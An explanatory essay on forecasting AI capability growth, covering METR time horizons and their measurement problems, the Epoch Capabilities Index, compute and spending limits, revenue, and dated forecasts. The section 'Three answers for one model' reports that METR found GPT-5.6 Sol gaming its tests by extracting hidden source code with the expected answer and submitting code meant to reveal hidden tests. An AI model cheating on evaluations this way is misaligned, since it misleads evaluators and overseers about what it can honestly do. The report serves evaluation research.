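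Many of the human times are estimates as well. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because nobody had attempted them or too few people had succeeded. Cotra, who works at METR, says this is more common for long tasks.

A March 2026 research note from METR compared estimates of task length with measured times where both existed. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than they appear, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This would make the time horizons of the strongest models too high.

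The note also recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon in several ways.

| Method | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

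In the second row, giving a model a better score on short tasks lowers its time horizon, which seems impossible. The cause is that Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost no failures there, so fitting them makes it flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. More tasks over 20 hours would constrain the curve at that end.

Leaving out the public tasks makes a big difference because of four machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded on them 0% to 50% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Because there are so few long tasks, a few can move the result by hours.

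To correct for noise in the human times, METR added more noise, measured how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the time horizon from zero to 60%. It considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these methods.

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the line on a logarithmic scale moves up without becoming steeper.

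An error that grows with task length would change the trend's slope. For example, if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

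This makes it risky to read too much into a bend in the time horizon plot. If longer tasks are hardly any harder, a small improvement in a model will add a lot to its time horizon, and progress will seem to accelerate. Progress will seem to stall if difficulty rises steeply with task length. Nobody knows how steeply it rises for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far. When they plotted AI ability directly, without converting it into human time, the result matched METR's trend almost exactly.

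### Three answers for one model

METR's results can also depend on what counts as completing a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to check its work.

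| How METR scores cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't consider any of these results robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Treating cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model will do the work as instructed, but it probably understates what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

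METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model when the direct evidence is poor, but evaluators who use the trend to judge a model can't then use that model as evidence that the trend has continued.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

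Test saturation makes it difficult to tell a stall from rapid progress. Suppose a test's hardest tasks are ten that each take a person 16 hours. With METR's formula and a β of 0.8, a model's expected score depends on its true time horizon as follows:

| True time horizon | Expected successes out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 2.5 |
| 16 hours | 5.0 |
| 64 hours | 7.5 |
| 256 hours | 9.0 |
| 1,024 hours | 9.7 |

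The time horizon quadruples at every step, but the last step adds less than one success. Anyone watching the scores would think progress was slowing. If one of the ten tasks were faulty and impossible to complete, the scores would flatten even sooner.

Saturation can also make progress appear to accelerate suddenly. A model that gets nine tasks right seems to have a time horizon of around 250 hours, but a lucky tenth success would push the estimate toward infinity. GPT-5.6 Sol's upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, comes from this kind of uncertainty.

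A stall could go unnoticed for the same reason. If METR could say only that each of the next four models had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the true horizons might be stuck at 20 hours or doubling with each model. A forecaster who extended the old trend in place of the missing measurements would miss a stall.

METR's evaluations were close to this point by mid-2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had managed before, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR described its results as consistent with the trend, and some extra information from Anthropic supported this. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including one about training a small language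 model quickly on a limited budget.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing four experts on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts may fail. METR's update on 20 November 2026 added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. This gives the strongest models room to score higher, but it relies more on estimates that can easily be wrong by a factor of four. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

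The update also tested work that a program can't mark automatically, which METR's earlier results mostly left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Developers can train models extensively on automatically marked tasks because the marks show which attempts to reinforce, so time horizons may be rising fastest on the tasks that are easiest for METR to score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's time horizons far exceed what OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their own companies.

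## Applying the indicators to AI capability growth

A forecaster can apply to AI the same indicators that distinguished solar modules from fusion. Nobody has tested these indicators on forecasts made in advance, so favorable results are only a reason to lean toward expecting continued growth.

| Indicator | Verdict for AI | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured record | Favors continued growth | Several measures are rising, though they overlap |
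| Small, quickly repeated units | Favors it weakly | Frequent new models, but ever larger data centers |
| Inputs able to keep growing | Favors it until about 2028, then counts against it | Fourfold yearly growth uses up room fast |
| Further method ready | Unknown | Nobody has measured well how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Paying users | Favors it | Sales more than tripled in eight months |

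### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, combines scores from many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The underlying model resembles METR's curve for time horizons:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Estimating these together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

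Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The rate for other models, starting with GPT-4, was 6 points a year. The faster trend implied a record of about 168 by early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record and about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report the score in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that it is only one data point.

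A model's score can change by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. That difference equals more than two months of progress on the trend.

Short lulls are also common and can look like plateaus. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162, which left the record two points below the trend. The record began rising again soon after each lull.

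The ECI can't show whether capability is growing exponentially, because its points are not amounts of anything. If a new index doubled with every 14 ECI points, the straight line since 2024 would become an exponential with a doubling time of one year, and every model would keep its rank. Some other rescaling could straighten any bend in the record, including the speedup in 2024.

On a single test, a steady rise in the index means that the odds of a correct answer multiply by the same factor with every 14 points. The factor differs between tests. If the odds triple every year, scores rise from 25% to 50%, 75% and then 90% over three years. The index can also show how far one developer is behind another. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out. If new models stopped beating old ones on tests that were still hard enough, the record score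 would stop rising on any scale.

### Whether the measures agree

Several measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI record increased by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024.

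The measures all show a speedup, but they differ on when it began and how large it was. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't have caused a speedup that began then. The later analysis sorted models by type, which put the break in September 2024 by design and increased the difference between the two rates.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures may share a bias. Most of the tests cover mathematics, science and programming and, like METR's tasks, have answers that a computer can mark. Even within the ECI, the ranking depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Performance may differ again on work outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real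 tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

AI's progress has been measured over time, and there was no sign of a slowdown as of November 2026. Fusion's progress, by contrast, had been slowing for years before it stalled.

### Quick experiments and large data centers

Training a leading AI model takes months and a huge data center, much like building a reactor. But researchers can test ideas on small models first, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Thirteen models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days, while France finished a reactor about every six months during its nuclear program.

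Data centers are the part of AI growth that most resembles fusion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, AI developers may find nobody willing to pay for the next, larger site, as happened to tokamak builders with their machines.

### Chips, money, power and people

| Input | Recent growth per year |
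| --- | --- |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centers, 2023–2025 | 3 times |

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) describes a slower pace than in 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a gap between chip generations. Developers are also getting more out of each chip. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

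A real decline in the cost of computing underlies the growth in AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

Better chips explain only part of the growth, and higher spending explains most of the rest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) put the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. It also estimated that the supply of AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

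Research labor is the hardest input to measure. OpenAI's total staff has grown about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold, but estimates differ, and many of the new employees work in sales or support.

### How long the pace can last

Growth this fast approaches even distant limits within a few years. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The United States generates about 490 gigawatts on average. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it would need all of that power by about the end of 2030.

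A less extreme limit comes from other users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world as a whole, so it was taking a growing share. The time until a group of developers uses everything is

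years left = ln(1 ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The table assumes that the developers keep growing fourfold a year.

| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | World supply triples yearly | World supply grows 2.5-fold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 years (2031) | 3.4 years (2029) |
| Five largest | 45% | 2.8 years (2028) | 1.7 years (2027) |

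The slowdown would begin before these dates, because other companies won't give up all of their chips. After that, the developers could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to almost 1% of world output and most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the spending. At 70% growth a year, spending would reach 10% of world output in four to five years. To keep computing power growing fourfold, spending would have to grow much faster, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up the economy.

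If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Suppose the world's computing power has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. If no chips wear out, computing power would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

If all ECI gains came from growth in computing power, slowing that growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold would cut progress from 14 points a year to about 4. If half the gains came from better methods instead, progress would fall to about 9 points a year. Nobody knows the real split, and better methods may depend on experiments that use a lot of computing power.

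Rising research effort was a poor warning of a slowdown in chips, but that effort was growing far more slowly than AI computing power is now. When growth is fourfold a year, a limit ten times higher than expected would delay the slowdown by less than two years. The recent pace can therefore probably continue until about 2028, but it would be surprising if computing power at the leading developers were still growing fourfold a year in the early 2030s.

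### The next method

Until 2024, developers improved their models mostly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Reasoning training comes after pretraining and reinforces attempts at a problem that reach a correct answer.

OpenAI's first reasoning models met the strict standard for a ready replacement when they were released. Customers could use them, and o1-mini scored 137 on the ECI, compared with 130 for the best non-reasoning model at the time. As with DNA sequencing, though, some of the gain came from a one-time switch.

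Developers could also expand reasoning training quickly because it started small. Suppose it took 2% of a training budget and grew tenfold every six months, while the whole budget grew fourfold a year. It would use up the budget in a little over a year, and could then grow only as fast as the budget did. Some forecasters expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The November record suggests progress hasn't slowed yet.

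AI is the most discussed candidate for the next method, since models now write code and run experiments for their developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply spending by about 4,000, so it can't last long. Spending is also an input, and as with chips, it can rise without speeding up progress.

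OpenAI sells these agents and has to persuade investors that they are valuable, so it benefits from figures like this one. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can rarely check them, and even honest users can misjudge how much AI helps. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the trial is weak evidence of how they affect programmers' speed today, but it is still a good reason to prefer measurements to surveys.

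Even large savings in labor may speed up research less than expected. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. If researchers also had to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments, the gain would be smaller.

AI assistance can't explain the 2024 speedup, because coding agents were then too weak to help much. It might explain part of Fable 5.2's jump, but a single score can't show that. Using AI to do AI research therefore meets only part of the standard for a ready method. Developers already do it, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much it speeds up progress.

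### Forecasts with dates

Dated forecasts allow a fairer test than arguments made after the fact. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that he didn't expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, because the technology seemed to have reached a plateau. The ECI record was almost flat that year, but GPT-5 went on to score 150 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and its time horizon was more than 30 times as long. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 also implied a ceiling that models had passed before the paper came out.

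Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Neither had happened across the software industry by those dates.

On 14 January 2026, according to her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess to more than 100. If her January uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she had given a horizon of more than 100 hours only about a 1% chance.

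By November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a work week. That is close to the top of her first range, so the January forecast was probably too low and the February one may have been too high.

Cotra had stayed close to the long-run trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, the long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 21 hours by the end of 2026. The faster doubling time since 2023, 131 days, gives about 42 hours. The shorter record was the better guide here, whereas the longer record was better for DNA sequencing in 2011.

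She also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning, because people usually split months-long projects into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might be able to work through much longer projects without becoming much more capable.

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, people still direct that research. If full automation doesn't happen by the deadline, the forecast will get a good Brier score of 0.01, but one outcome isn't enough to judge whether 10% was the right probability.

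### Customers and the wider economy

AI developers have plenty of paying customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Two years earlier the figure was $2.1 billion. The total is rough because the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Growth may have slowed a little after the first quarter.

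This income supports continued improvement by paying for chips and research, but it doesn't show that capability is improving. You and Bye expect sales to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers haven't started using them. They suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and that growth could be a series of S-curves, with no way yet to know how many remain. If sales kept tripling every year, they would match the current world economy in about six years, so growth will have to slow unless AI transforms the economy first.

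Customers' payments also don't measure what they gain from AI. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of companies said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Similarly, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

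In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large savings came only after they redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations there need evidence from real use before they trust a new system. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5% of working hours.

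Radiology supports their view. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training positions.

Critics reply that AI needs less reorganization than electricity did. It runs on computers that companies already own, people can start using it without asking anyone, and agents may do some of the work of fitting it into a business. The growth in sales since 2024 is good evidence for this in programming, but much weaker evidence in hospitals or courts.

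Another reply is that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't slow AI research, since developers can use a new model as soon as they train it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy while capability keeps growing quickly, at least until developers need the rest of the economy to pay for more computing power.

### Where the comparison with cost curves breaks down

A cost curve tracks the price of something that stays the same, such as a watt of solar capacity, which did the same job in 2012 as in 1980. The closest equivalent for AI is the price of reaching a fixed test score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a difficult science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,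 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower but still rapid fall of five- to tenfold a year. Both results concern prices, which a developer can hold down by accepting losses. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

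Falling prices for existing abilities don't show that new ones are coming. Solar modules could keep getting cheaper without doing anything new, whereas the strongest claims about AI concern work that no model can do yet. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests was possible only with more expensive models. The best score at any price and the price of matching an earlier score can therefore change independently, so forecasters have to say which one they are predicting.

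The other difference is that AI can contribute to its own improvement, whereas a cheaper solar module doesn't make solar engineers better at their jobs. Suppose the next 14 ECI points take 12 months, and each step of that size makes research 20% faster. The following steps would take 10 months, then 8.3, then 6.9. If this pattern continued, infinitely many steps would fit into six years, so something would have to interrupt it. But if each step also required 50% more research than the one before, the steps would take 12, 15 and then 19 months, and progress would slow.

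Chips offer a partial precedent, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. That help never made the growth rate of transistor counts keep rising, because the work was also getting harder. AI could help with much more of the research than a design program can, but nobody has measured how much it speeds up that research, or how quickly the research is getting harder, well enough to tell which effect is larger.
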